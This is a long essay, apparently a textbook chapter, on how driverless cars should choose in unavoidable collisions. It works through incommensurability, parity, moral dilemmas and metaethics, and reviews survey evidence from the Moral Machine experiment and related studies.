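*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) uses a training exercise adapted from Vincent Bonnemains, Claire Saurel and Catherine Tessier. An empty driverless car is waiting at a red light on its way to a customer. A human driver comes from the left on green at normal speed, and a pedestrian suddenly starts to cross in front of him. The driverless car calculates that the driver will hit her. It can stay where it is or move forward and block his path.

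Here the manufacturer is a bystander, because its car threatens nobody. The manufacturer has a positive duty to help the pedestrian and a negative duty not to injure the driver. Thomson's exemption for redirecting a threat does not apply, since blocking the road would create a new danger. In one of Thomson's hospital cases, a ceiling is about to fall on five patients. A pump could hold it up, but running the pump would release lethal fumes into a sixth patient's room. She thinks it is clear that nobody may start the pump.

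The driver is not quite like the sixth patient, because his own car threatens the pedestrian. He has done nothing wrong, but he is part of the danger, as a robotaxi's passenger is. Putting some of the risk on him is easier to justify than putting it on a cyclist in the next lane.

Suppose the pedestrian has a 0.50 risk of death if the empty car stays put, and the driver has a 0.05 risk if the car blocks his path. Harm minimisation favours blocking, and a limit of 0.10 would allow it. But drivers often brake at the last moment, so some of the car's alarms will be false. With these figures, harm minimisation would favour blocking whenever more than one alarm in ten was correct, which could mean nearly nine needless crashes for every pedestrian in real danger. Drivers would also have to worry that any waiting car might pull out in front of them at a green light.

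The car may therefore intervene only when the collision is nearly certain and the driver is unlikely to be badly hurt, for example because he is going slowly enough for his seat belt and airbag to protect him. In those conditions, it probably must intervene. A human bystander can usually refuse a dangerous rescue because he might be killed, but when the car is empty, the company risks only the vehicle and a fare.

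## Asking whether every situation has one right answer

Harm minimisation, maximin and rights-based constraints can lead to different manoeuvres given the same data, and there may be no single best choice for the car to make. Two manoeuvres might be equally good, or impossible to rank against each other. In some emergencies every manoeuvre might be wrong, or several might be acceptable without any being required.

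### Ties

A car on an empty road comes to a fallen branch. It can pass on the left or right with the same clearance and risk. Neither side is the single best choice, but either is acceptable because no other option is better.

Ties matter more for a policy than for a single choice. A planner needs some way to break them, and the simplest is to take the first candidate in the list. In the three-way example with perfect knowledge, swerving right (B) kills the cyclist and swerving left (C) kills the passenger. A planner that counts deaths and happens to list right before left would kill the cyclist every time. In a thousand such emergencies, a thousand cyclists and no passengers would die. A coin toss would divide the deaths about equally. Both policies lead to the same total number of deaths, but anyone who cares how risk is spread will see a difference between them.

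### Manoeuvres that resist ranking

In an example from the New Statesman (2021), a self-driving car swerves to miss a fox and exposes its passenger to a slight risk of death. No unit measures both a fox's life and a passenger's safety. Ruth Chang argues in *Hard Choices* that options can be compared without a common unit, and some of these comparisons are easy. The car should hit the fox rather than drive off a cliff, for example. A choice is hard when each option is better in some respect and neither seems at least as good as the other overall.

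The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts Joseph Raz's example of a choice between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem equally good either, because a slightly improved legal career would still not be clearly better than the musical one. Chang calls this reasoning the small-improvement argument.

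It also applies to the three-way example. Braking in lane (A) gives each of two pedestrians a 0.20 risk of death, while swerving (B) gives the cyclist a 0.30 risk. A regulator might see that B has fewer expected deaths and that A spares somebody who did nothing wrong, and judge that neither is better overall. B+ is the same swerve with slightly harder braking, which cuts the cyclist's risk to 0.29.

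1. Neither A nor B is better than the other.
2. B+ is better than B, because the cyclist is safer and nobody else is affected.
3. B+ is not better than A. If a risk of 0.30 left the matter open, so does 0.29.
4. If A and B were equally good, anything better than B would also be better than A. B+ would then be better than A, which contradicts step 3.
5. So A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

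With the fallen branch, by contrast, a little extra clearance on the left would settle the matter, so that case is a real tie.

A committed harm-minimiser will reject step 1. Other critics say that one manoeuvre is better and the regulator doesn't know which. Chang replies with the example of someone who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier, even after a dollop of cream has improved the pie. The taster is the authority on how the desserts taste to her, so she isn't missing any information. But nobody has that authority over how a cyclist's risk weighs against two pedestrians'. Chang says that practical certainty is enough for such judgements, but accepts that it is harder to reach when the stakes are high. Since lives are at stake here, one manoeuvre may well be better without the regulator knowing it.

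John Broome argues that when a situation seems to have no single right answer, the reason is vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. This explanation needs few new assumptions, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague, but Broome's own argument for it relies on a principle that other philosophers have challenged with many counterexamples.

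Raz concludes that such options are incomparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, proposes instead that they can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her argument, adapted to the car, starts with a version of B that gives the cyclist a 0.90 risk and is clearly worse than A, then lowers that risk by 0.01 at a time until it reaches 0.30. Chang thinks such a small change cannot turn comparable options into incomparable ones, so A and B must still be comparable at the end. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this exploits the vagueness of "comparable". Similar reasoning would prove that one grain of sand is a heap, because removing a single grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

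An ordinary cost function cannot represent parity, because it gives each manoeuvre one number, and of any two numbers either one is larger or they are equal. According to Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts the values involved. Giving each manoeuvre a range of scores, and leaving two manoeuvres unranked if their ranges overlap, does not solve the problem, because the ranges for B and B+ would also overlap even though B+ is plainly better than B. *Parity, interval value, and choice* includes a mathematical proof that ranges of value cannot represent parity.

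Wlodek Rabinowicz has a more useful approach. One option is better than another if we are rationally required to prefer it, and two are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Under the mixed rule, a higher weight *w* puts more emphasis on the highest individual risk and less on the total. If any weight from 0.25 to 0.75 is reasonable, B+ ranks above B at every reasonable weight. It ranks above A when *w* is below 0.55 and below A when *w* is higher. So B+ is better than B but on a par with A, as the regulator judged. The software only has to store a range of weights instead of one.

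A planner that replans ten times a second needs a further rule. Suppose it begins B and then switches to A, which it may do because neither is better. The delay has raised each pedestrian's risk under A to 0.22. The planner switches back, but by now the cyclist's risk under B has risen to 0.33. Both switches were between options on a par, yet the car has ended up with a worse version of the manoeuvre it began with. Philosophers discuss the same problem for people who keep switching careers. Broome argues that a person should stand by her earlier choice unless she is prepared to disown it. The equivalent rule for a car is never to abandon a manoeuvre for one that is merely on a par with it.

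How to choose depends on which explanation is right. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, would let a machine toss a coin between options that are incomparable or whose ranking is indeterminate, but not between options on a par. When options are on a par, the agent has to commit to one, and by committing she gives herself a new reason to favour it. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2023), in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, reply that robots cannot create reasons by an act of will, and they doubt that designers or users can do it for them.

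Chang wants machines to recognise hard choices and pass them to people. That is sensible for software that gives career advice, but a car with half a second left to act has no time to consult anyone. Somebody would have to make the commitment in advance, by writing it into the driving policy. A manufacturer does not obviously have the standing to do so, because it would be deciding which strangers to endanger, whereas a woman who commits to law over music is deciding about her own life. A public body that answers to all of those strangers has a better claim to make the commitment.

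### Situations in which every manoeuvre is wrong

Two small children run into the road, one from each side, and the car can avoid either but not both. Some philosophers would call this a genuine moral dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* defines one as a situation in which an agent is required to do each of two things but cannot do both, and neither requirement overrides the other, so she does something wrong whichever she chooses.

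Bernard Williams and Ruth Barcan Marcus argued that such dilemmas exist, citing what people feel afterwards. A human driver who hit one of the children would feel guilty, and other people would think less of her if she didn't. She would have felt just as guilty if she had hit the other child instead. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, she would have done wrong whichever child she hit.

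Critics reply that the argument is circular. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will feel terrible, but she feels regret rather than guilt, because she has done nothing wrong. Even real guilt is weak evidence of wrongdoing. In Terrance McConnell's example, a man named Bill is driving carefully, with the right of way, when a seven-year-old on a sled skids under his car and dies. Bill's guilt is understandable, but he is not at fault, because he could not have seen the boy coming.

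There is also a logical objection. Write *O* for "ought", *C* for "can", and *L* and *R* for avoiding the child on the left and the child on the right. The dilemma is that *O(L)* and *O(R)* are both true but *C(L and R)* is false. Two common principles then lead to a contradiction:

$$O(L) \wedge O(R) \rightarrow O(L \wedge R) \qquad\qquad O(L \wedge R) \rightarrow C(L \wedge R)$$

Suppose a driver ought to avoid each of two children but cannot avoid both. Under the principle philosophers call agglomeration, someone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, so the driver ought to avoid both children. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that she can avoid both, which contradicts the case. Williams gave up agglomeration. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, considers this too crude. A driver who ought to signal and ought to check her mirror surely ought to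 do both, so Beirlaen keeps agglomeration for duties that someone can fulfil together.

A second objection remains. The driver ought to avoid both children, but she can avoid the one on the right only by hitting the one on the left. If people ought to do whatever their duties unavoidably involve, she ought to hit the child on the left, which she also ought not to do. Anyone who believes in moral dilemmas has to reject that principle or accept that the same act can be both required and forbidden.

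Sceptics about moral dilemmas think the driver has only one duty, to avoid one child or the other. This view is natural when someone can rescue only one of two drowning swimmers. It is harder to accept here, because the car runs a child over rather than failing to rescue her. Still, the sceptics have the better case, because the logical objections to dilemmas are strong and the argument from guilt is weak.

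Whether moral dilemmas are real matters less to a company in practice than it may seem. If they are, "the car chose best" can only mean that it took the least wrong option available, and the company's policy must still define that option. Either way, the company may owe the family an explanation, an apology or compensation. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) points out that such obligations do not show that a dilemma was genuine. By the same reasoning, a company cannot avoid them by showing that it did nothing wrong.

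Marcus also held that rules are consistent if people could obey all of them in some possible circumstances, and that people should arrange their lives and institutions to make conflicts rarer. A driving policy can help do this by limiting speed, since a car that cannot avoid both children at 50 km/h might avoid them at 30 km/h.

### Theories that permit several manoeuvres

Some moral theories are designed to permit more than one action in a given situation. Suppose that the only rule for overtaking a cyclist is that nobody's risk of death may exceed 5 in a million. If a close pass gives her a risk of 4 in a million and a wide pass gives both her and the passenger a risk of 3 in a million, the rule permits either, and it also permits the car to wait behind her. Whichever option the car takes, its choice is permissible rather than best, and the designer may let journey time or comfort decide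 among them.

Satisficing theories go further and hold that people may choose what is good enough even when something better is available. Defenders usually argue that moderation is a virtue, but it is mainly a virtue in people who accept less for themselves. A car that passes a cyclist at a merely safe enough distance gives up some of her safety. If it could reduce her risk without making anyone worse off, the fact that the pass was already safe enough would be a poor reason not to.

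A permission also differs from what the philosopher Thomas Hill calls a gap, where a theory cannot determine what to do. A rule that the car must not involve bystanders in other people's mistakes has a gap when a pedestrian and a cyclist both break the law at once. If a rule permits two manoeuvres, a designer can choose between them for other reasons, but if the rule has a gap, the designer still has a moral question to answer.

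### Whether disagreement shows that there is no truth

All of this allows that many situations have one right answer. John Mackie denied that any situation has an objectively right answer, partly because moral codes vary greatly between and within societies. He argued that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round, an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* also uses. Mackie thought the influence of people's ways of life on their moral views explained the variation better than the idea that some societies perceive objective values well and others badly. He attributed scientific disagreement, by contrast, to inadequate evidence.

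On Mackie's view, "the car chose best" is false if it means that the manoeuvre was objectively morally best, though the car may still have done best by a published standard. A designer who agrees with Mackie can still try to prevent deaths, because she and nearly everyone else want that, but she cannot claim that a moral fact requires it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that moral opinions could grow out of ways of life whether or not there are moral facts. So Mackie's explanation at most removes one reason to believe in such facts.

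Moral realists, who think there are moral truths independent of anyone's opinion, reply that many moral disputes rest on mistakes about ordinary facts, and that bias and self-interest distort others. For example, a company that sells cars has a motive to be convinced by arguments for protecting passengers. Realists also note that opinions have converged on some questions, such as slavery. Derek Parfit added that people have pursued moral philosophy without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement.

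Some realists also concede that a few questions have no determinate answer, perhaps because the values involved are incommensurable. This concession is of limited help in explaining disputes over whether a car may swerve at a cyclist, because people in those disputes hold confident opinions, and careful people would presumably stop doing so if they saw that the question had no answer.

For a realist, "the car chose best" means that its manoeuvre really was best, whatever anyone thinks, but this does not tell her which manoeuvre is best. Sarah McGrath argues that a person's belief is not knowledge if someone else denies it and there is no more reason to think the other person mistaken than the believer. Two equally informed and careful regulators who disagree about A and B would then both lack knowledge, even if one of them is right. Some philosophers think a regulator may stand firm in such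 a case, but her doing so does not give the other regulator, or the public, a reason to agree. A realist who has to set a policy therefore needs a way to act while uncertain about morality.

### Which disagreements facts could end

When a ball rolls into the road, one engineer wants the car to brake hard in case a child follows. Another objects that the driver behind will run into it. Because both want as few injuries as possible, they disagree only about how often children follow balls and how often hard braking causes a crash, and enough data would settle both questions.

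The choice between A and B is different. Two engineers can accept the same crash figures and still disagree about it, because one of them thinks it is wrong to steer at an uninvolved cyclist.

That is not enough to make the disagreement radical, which for philosophers means that it would persist in ideal conditions, without bias and after thorough reflection. One engineer might be biased because she cycles to work, and either might change her mind after seeing what her principle implies in other cases. Evidence of radical disagreement is hard to get. John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich cite white Americans in the South, who are more tolerant of violent responses to insults than those in the North. The social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett trace this difference to settlers from herding societies, where a fierce reputation deterred cattle thieves. The difference does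 not seem to rest on any factual mistake. But Doris and his colleagues admit that the case is tentative, and nobody has shown that Southerners and Northerners would still disagree after long reflection.

### What relativists and expressivists can say about a policy

Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a person or group. On this view, "the car chose best" means roughly that the car made the manoeuvre those standards favour. Simple versions of the view have trouble explaining disagreement. For example, one engineer might say that swerving is wrong while a colleague says it is permissible. If she is only reporting that she disapproves of swerving, and he is only reporting that he does not, both reports can be true and the engineers do not disagree about whether swerving is wrong.

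Relativism does not imply that every policy is as acceptable as any other, although people sometimes infer that it does. If a city's standards forbid cars to endanger bystanders, a policy of swerving at cyclists is wrong by those standards, even if the manufacturer approves of it. People can also overlook what their own standards imply. A company that believes every life counts equally, but gives its passengers double weight in its software, is wrong by its own standards. The main difficulty for relativists is deciding whose standards count when the manufacturer, the passenger and the cyclist belong to different groups.

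For expressivists, moral statements do not report facts of any kind. Someone who says that the car chose best is expressing approval of what it did, perhaps along with a wish that other cars do the same. Moral disagreement is a conflict between attitudes that cannot all be satisfied. This fits traffic rather well, because a car can't both swerve and stay in its lane, so people who want different things from it are in real conflict even if none of them has a false belief. Expressivists can still criticise a policy for relying on wrong crash figures or combining incompatible aims. They need a procedure for settling conflicts as much as realists need one for handling doubt.

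### What can be decided without a full ranking

Economists and philosophers often assume that a justified choice must be at least as good as every alternative. Amartya Sen's weaker rule requires only that no alternative be better. A planner can follow Sen's rule without ranking all the options, because it only has to reject those that are worse than another option.

Dominated manoeuvres are the easiest to rule out. Suppose the three-way example had a fourth option, D, in which the car brakes in lane, but later, so each pedestrian's risk is 0.25 and nobody else is in danger. A is better than D for both pedestrians and no worse for anyone else. People who disagree about harm minimisation, maximin and bystanders' rights can all reject D, whether they are realists or expressivists. The comparison has to include everyone, though. If braking later made a crash with the car behind less likely, D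 would no longer be dominated.

Sometimes the planner can rule out more options. Under the mixed rule, B ranks above C at every weight, so anyone who accepts some version of that rule can reject C without settling on a weight. Someone who thinks the car must never endanger the cyclist cannot reject C, because B is the option she considers forbidden. How many options a planner can rule out therefore depends on which moral views its designers take seriously.

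They can also show that some reasons are irrelevant. A cyclist's reflective jacket may properly affect the planner's choice if it helps the sensors locate her, because the risk estimates are then more accurate. If the estimates are the same with and without the jacket, no serious moral view gives the jacket any weight. Whether the passenger pays for a premium subscription is irrelevant too. An engineer can test for this by running one simulated emergency twice, changing only the subscription, and treating any difference in the manoeuvre as a fault.

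## Finding out what people think the car should do

Designers who want to know which moral views to take seriously can start by asking people. Psychologists have done this on a very large scale, and the answers depend heavily on whether people imagine themselves in the car and on which answers the researchers allow.

### Approving of a car and wanting to ride in it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) describe six online surveys of Americans, with a combined sample of 1,928. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Respondents also rated how engineers should program the car, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties). The median answer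 was 85.

In the second survey, the researchers varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but support was already strong when the sacrifice would save five.

People were much less willing to buy such a car. When respondents in the third survey imagined riding with a relative, they still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But on a 100-point scale, their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them both was 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, respondents divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that kills its own passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a choice for other people's cars, but only 33 as a choice for the respondents' own cars.

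Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Respondents seem to agree that everyone would be better off if all cars minimised casualties, yet each has a reason to ride in one that protects her. Respondents also did not want the usual remedy, a rule binding everybody. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice was below the midpoint in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a driverless car was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

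This opposition does not fit the textbook version of a social dilemma. A fisherman who would overfish if left alone still has a reason to vote for a quota, because it protects the stock he lives on. Similarly, someone who is on foot as often as in a car would gain from a rule that sacrifices one passenger to save ten pedestrians. But the sixth survey cast respondents as passengers, so they may have thought only about what they would lose. They may also distrust governments with such a rule. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations.

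Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that forcing cars to minimise casualties could increase deaths by putting buyers off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year whatever they did in unavoidable collisions, and that the rule would prevent another 10 a year. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take a century to make up for the lives lost. The reasoning is sound, but it relies on people doing what they said in the surveys. The surveys date from 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a driverless car, and the researchers warn that the gap between what people approve of and what they would buy may not last. Robotaxi passengers also don't buy the car, and they are unlikely to ask about its collision policy before they get in.

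The 76% figure is also for a trade of one life for ten. In the three-way example, swerving into the lorry (C) endangers the passenger but cuts expected deaths only from 0.40 to 0.35, which is much closer to the one-for-one trade that 23% approved of.

### Forty million choices

The largest study of this kind is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in 2016. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). About 2.3 million people took part.

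Each user judged 13 accidents in which a driverless car could not avoid killing someone. For each accident, the user saw one outcome in which the car stayed on course and one in which it swerved, and clicked on the one she preferred. In one accident, the car's brakes had failed. Staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

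A single answer to that case reveals little, because the user might care about the boy, the signal or the swerve. The researchers therefore used conjoint analysis, a statistical method that isolates each factor by averaging over all the others. For age, the quantity they estimated is

$$\Delta = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly})$$

The figure for age was 0.49, where zero would mean that age made no difference. When one group was young and the other elderly, users spared the young about 75 times in 100. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists the figures for all nine factors.

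| Users tended to spare | Rather than | Difference in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | Pets | 0.58 |
| More people | Fewer people | 0.51 |
| The young | The elderly | 0.49 |
| Pedestrians crossing legally | Pedestrians crossing illegally | 0.35 |
| People of higher social status | People of lower social status | 0.35 |
| Fit people | Less fit people | 0.16 |
| Women | Men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians | Passengers | 0.10 |
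| Those who live if the car stays on course | Those who live if it swerves | 0.06 |

If a planner simply added these numbers, swerving right (B) would seem to beat braking (A) by 0.10 in the three-way example. Braking endangers two people crossing illegally, while swerving endangers one cyclist riding lawfully. The preference for saving more people counts 0.51 in favour of B, and the preferences for sparing the lawful and for staying on course count 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41 in favour of A.

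The sum is meaningless, though. The 0.51 is an average over groups of different sizes, and the effect was weaker when only one extra life was at stake. Effects averaged over thousands of mixed scenarios also need not sum to the combined effect in a particular one. And every death in the Moral Machine is certain, whereas A and B involve risks of 0.20 and 0.30, so its forty million decisions do not establish how people would weigh those risks.

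The users also selected themselves by visiting the site. The standard error on the age figure is very small, at 0.0008, but it measures only random noise. People who had never heard of the site, or who closed it in disgust, are missing from the data no matter how many others responded.

The 492,921 users who filled in a questionnaire about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion provide a partial answer. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Men, for instance, were a little less inclined than women to spare women, but still tended to do so. A sample with a different mix of ages or incomes would therefore probably have leaned the same way on each factor. This does not help if the visitors differed from other people in some way the questionnaire left out.

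### Three groups of countries

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with historical ties to France.

The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. Users in the Southern cluster also favoured women and fit people more strongly, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. The preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for the lawful over the unlawful were about equally strong in all three clusters.

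These differences are easy to exaggerate. Before grouping the countries, the researchers rescaled each country's scores relative to the others, which emphasizes differences even between countries that share the same preference. For example, a country with a weaker preference for sparing the young does not necessarily prefer to spare the old.

Some of the variation may reflect local conditions rather than different moral principles. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who cross illegally, and Awad and colleagues suggest this is because they are used to seeing people break rules without punishment. If so, people in two countries could agree that those who take needless risks should bear more of the danger, and disagree only about whether crossing against a signal is needlessly risky. Where drivers ignore signals too, waiting for one may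 not make anybody safer.

The split over numbers and age is harder to explain away. Users from individualistic cultures had a stronger preference for saving more people, while users from collectivist cultures, which stress respect for older members of the community, had a weaker preference for saving the young. Hölzer asks whether manufacturers would then have to build a different version of the car for each country. He also points out that current systems cannot reliably detect a person's age.

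### Adding a third answer

The Moral Machine only lets people choose between two outcomes, so someone who thinks a car should ignore age cannot say so directly. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this format created some of the preferences it seemed to reveal.

They put simpler questions to 2,352 people in roughly representative samples from the United States and Britain. One randomly chosen group had to pick between two policies, such as killing elderly people to save children or the reverse. The other group could also choose to "treat the lives of children and elderly people equally".

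When people had to favor one group, 87.7% chose to save women over men. Given the option to treat men and women equally, 97.9% took it. With an equal-treatment option, the share who would save children over elderly people fell from 96.1% to 22.2%, and the share who would save more people over fewer fell from 99.6% to 60.0%.

The Moral Machine researchers objected in a published reply that the third option was the only one without the word "kill". An equally accurate wording would be that the car should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people, and far fewer respondents might have liked that. Some of those who chose equal treatment may have thought that nobody would die.

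Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a second survey, of 843 Americans. Under the third option, the car would now decide whom to kill and whom to save without considering, for example, whether the person was a man or a woman. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%, and support for ignoring social status was 84.7%. But support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%, and 53.1% preferred to spare people who obey the law.

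Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair correctly reported in a 2025 book that 81.6% wanted to save more people and 17.9% chose equal treatment. The supplementary table reverses the two percentages, which led Hölzer to conclude that the book was probably wrong. Paulo and colleagues note in their 2024 chapter that Bigman confirmed to them that the mistake is in the table.

The published article supports the correction. Bigman and Gray wrote that the second survey differed substantially from the first only on the question of lawfulness. A jump from 39.7% to 81.6% in support for equal treatment regardless of numbers would have been a far bigger difference. So a large majority wants the car to save more people, even when equal treatment is an option.

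In a third survey, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as how many people are at risk, to one that also considers age, gender and status. Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white people, the results might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want cars to discriminate by race.

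After the 13 accidents, Moral Machine users could adjust nine sliders, one for each factor, and the midpoint meant treating both sides equally. Among the 585,531 users who moved at least one slider, the preferences for humans, for more people, for the young and for the lawful remained strong. For social status, however, most chose equality, although their choices in the accidents had favoured people of higher status, so they apparently did not endorse that bias.

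The slider data are weaker evidence for the other preferences than they look. Each slider started at a position that the software had estimated from the user's earlier choices, so moving it to the middle meant contradicting those choices. Paulo and colleagues point out that people tend to avoid contradicting themselves.

### What "equally" tells the car to do

Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that earlier surveys conflated impartiality with the rule that decides what the car does. Impartiality rules out certain reasons for a choice, such as the victim's sex. A car that must hit either a man or a woman still needs a separate rule to decide which.

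Researchers tested three impartial rules on 102 people: stay on course, choose at random, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each participant answered nine questions, which paired each rule with a dilemma about age, sex or social status. Participants chose the impartial option in 76.1% of answers when it was to stay on course, 67.0% when it was to choose at random, and 61.1% when it was to alternate.

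People may like staying on course because it does not involve a deliberate decision to kill someone. But it does not give everyone an equal chance, because whoever is in front of the car dies. It also works badly as a complete policy. Suppose a car is heading for a mother and her child and could swerve to miss either one, but not both. Staying on course would kill them both. A sensible policy would first reject that option, then use an impartial rule to choose which one to save.

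Participants were less impartial about age than about sex or status. They chose an impartial option 89.5% of the time when the people at risk were a man and a woman, and 73.5% when they were a doctor and a homeless person, but only 41.2% when they were a child and an elderly person. In the other 58.8% of answers on age, they preferred to save the young.

The sample is small, but the questions are clearer than the earlier ones because respondents could see what the car would do. The answers on age vary so much with the format that a regulator could find a survey to support almost any rule about age. The share favouring the young was about 75% in the Moral Machine and 96% in Bigman and Gray's forced choice. It was 22% and then 39% when they added an equality option, and 59% when that option became a concrete rule. The samples also differ, but Bigman and Gray assigned people to the first two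 of their formats at random, so the drop from 96% to 22% must come from the question.

### The people who design the cars

Opinion surveys mostly leave out the people who will write the policy. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 of these people for *All things equal*, mostly in Western countries and about half in Switzerland. Thirty-three had direct experience of developing driverless cars, ten had worked on related automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators.

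The interviewers described two cases. In the first, a car comes round a blind bend and has to hit one of two pedestrians. In the second, a boulder falls onto the road, and the car can either hit it and kill the occupant or mount the pavement and kill a pedestrian. Once an expert had answered, the interviewer might add people to the car, make someone a child, or place a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road to see whether the answer changed.

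Milford and colleagues did not tally the first answers, because they wanted to know what would change people's minds. Thirteen experts kept their opinion in both cases and eight changed it in both. Six changed it only for the two pedestrians and two only for the boulder. Eleven wavered without adopting a new view, and six avoided the question. One of those six said there was no correct answer and the car might as well toss a coin.

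The most common reason, from 17 experts, was the number of lives. Some of them argued that a group's movements are harder to predict than one person's, so steering towards the single person makes the outcome more certain. Another expert observed that a car driving into a group would not hit everyone in it, which is a reason against steering towards the single person. One who considered swerving to save a school bus thought first of the company's public image, then decided that killing the one person would also look bad.

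Ten experts appealed to the rules of the road. One would not program a car to cross a double yellow line and would let it hit the person who was breaking the law. Another rejected the concept of jaywalking because it deprives people of public space.

Responsibility also mattered to ten people. In the boulder case, eight refused to let the car mount the pavement, however many people were in the car, because the occupants had accepted the risks of travelling and the pedestrian had not. One of them applied this even to children, reasoning that their parents had accepted the risk for them.

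Only three experts insisted on protecting the occupants in every case. One of them had heard from several companies that this was their highest priority. Five would consider what sort of people the potential victims were, and one of these wanted to know how valuable each person was to society and how badly others would miss them. Users of the Moral Machine likewise spared criminals less often than they spared ordinary adults. Such judgements are hard to reconcile with the 89.9% who preferred a car that ignores personal features.

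Because each interview went differently, the numbers cannot show which reason matters most to experts in general, but they do show that the people who build driverless cars disagree about much the same things as philosophers do. If a company lets its engineers decide, its policy will depend on which engineers it employs.

### From what people think to what the car should do

A regulator can use these findings to judge which policies people would resist. A policy of ignoring people's sex would meet little resistance in the countries that Bigman and Gray surveyed, and so would a policy of sparing ten people rather than one. Any policy about age would be controversial. These findings describe people's opinions, and a regulator would need a further argument to conclude what the car ought to do.

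Suppose four people in five think the car should save the larger group. We can conclude that it should only if we add another premise, such as "the car ought to do what most people think it ought to do". That premise is a moral claim, which no survey can establish. If a second survey found that most people accepted it, that would be another fact about opinion, and we would need the same premise again to draw a moral conclusion from it. Philosophers call this the gap between "is" and "ought". Hölzer warns that people who give surveys more weight risk overlooking it.

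The philosopher John Harris, whose criticism Paulo and colleagues discuss, considers the Moral Machine useless for reasons like these. He compares it to deciding whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they prefer. He also complains that users click without information or reflection, as if playing a computer game, whereas real public morality has developed over centuries of history, art and personal experience.

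Harris is right about anyone who would copy the Moral Machine's results into a planner. But Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped create it, rejects that use. He has explained that the team included social status and fitness partly to show that nobody should follow the results blindly.

Public opinion can still matter, even though a policy isn't right just because people favor it. The simplest reason is that opinion affects whether people will accept the car. If a policy frightens people away from a safer car, more of them die in ordinary crashes, and nearly everyone agrees that this counts against the policy. This argument rests on the moral premise that deaths are bad, and the survey only provides evidence of how people would react. Because the argument gives weight to foolish objections as well as good ones, it is a reason to explain an unpopular policy before abandoning it.

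A bolder argument treats a majority as evidence of the right answer. The Marquis de Condorcet gave it a mathematical form in the eighteenth century. If each of *n* people, where *n* is odd, has a probability *p* of being right, independently of the others, then the probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

If 1,001 people are each right 51% of the time, the majority is right about 74% of the time, and with a million people it is almost certain to be right. But if each person is right only 49% of the time, the majority is just as reliably wrong. The theorem also requires people's mistakes to be independent. The answers on age suggest they are not, because a change of wording moved a large share of respondents in the same direction.

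Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and phrasing of cases influence professional philosophers' moral judgements as well as lay people's. Paulo and colleagues use this finding to argue against dismissing lay opinion. It is a good reply to someone who would leave everything to experts, though it gives no reason to trust the public more.

The best reason to listen to the public is that they bear the risk. A company that sends cars through a town endangers people who never agreed to it, and it owes them a policy they could reasonably accept. It can hardly find out what they could accept without hearing their objections. The case is stronger when there is no expert consensus to rely on, as the 46 interviews suggest. This argument supports collecting considered opinions rather than quick clicks, which is better done in workshops where people hear the evidence and argue before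 they answer.

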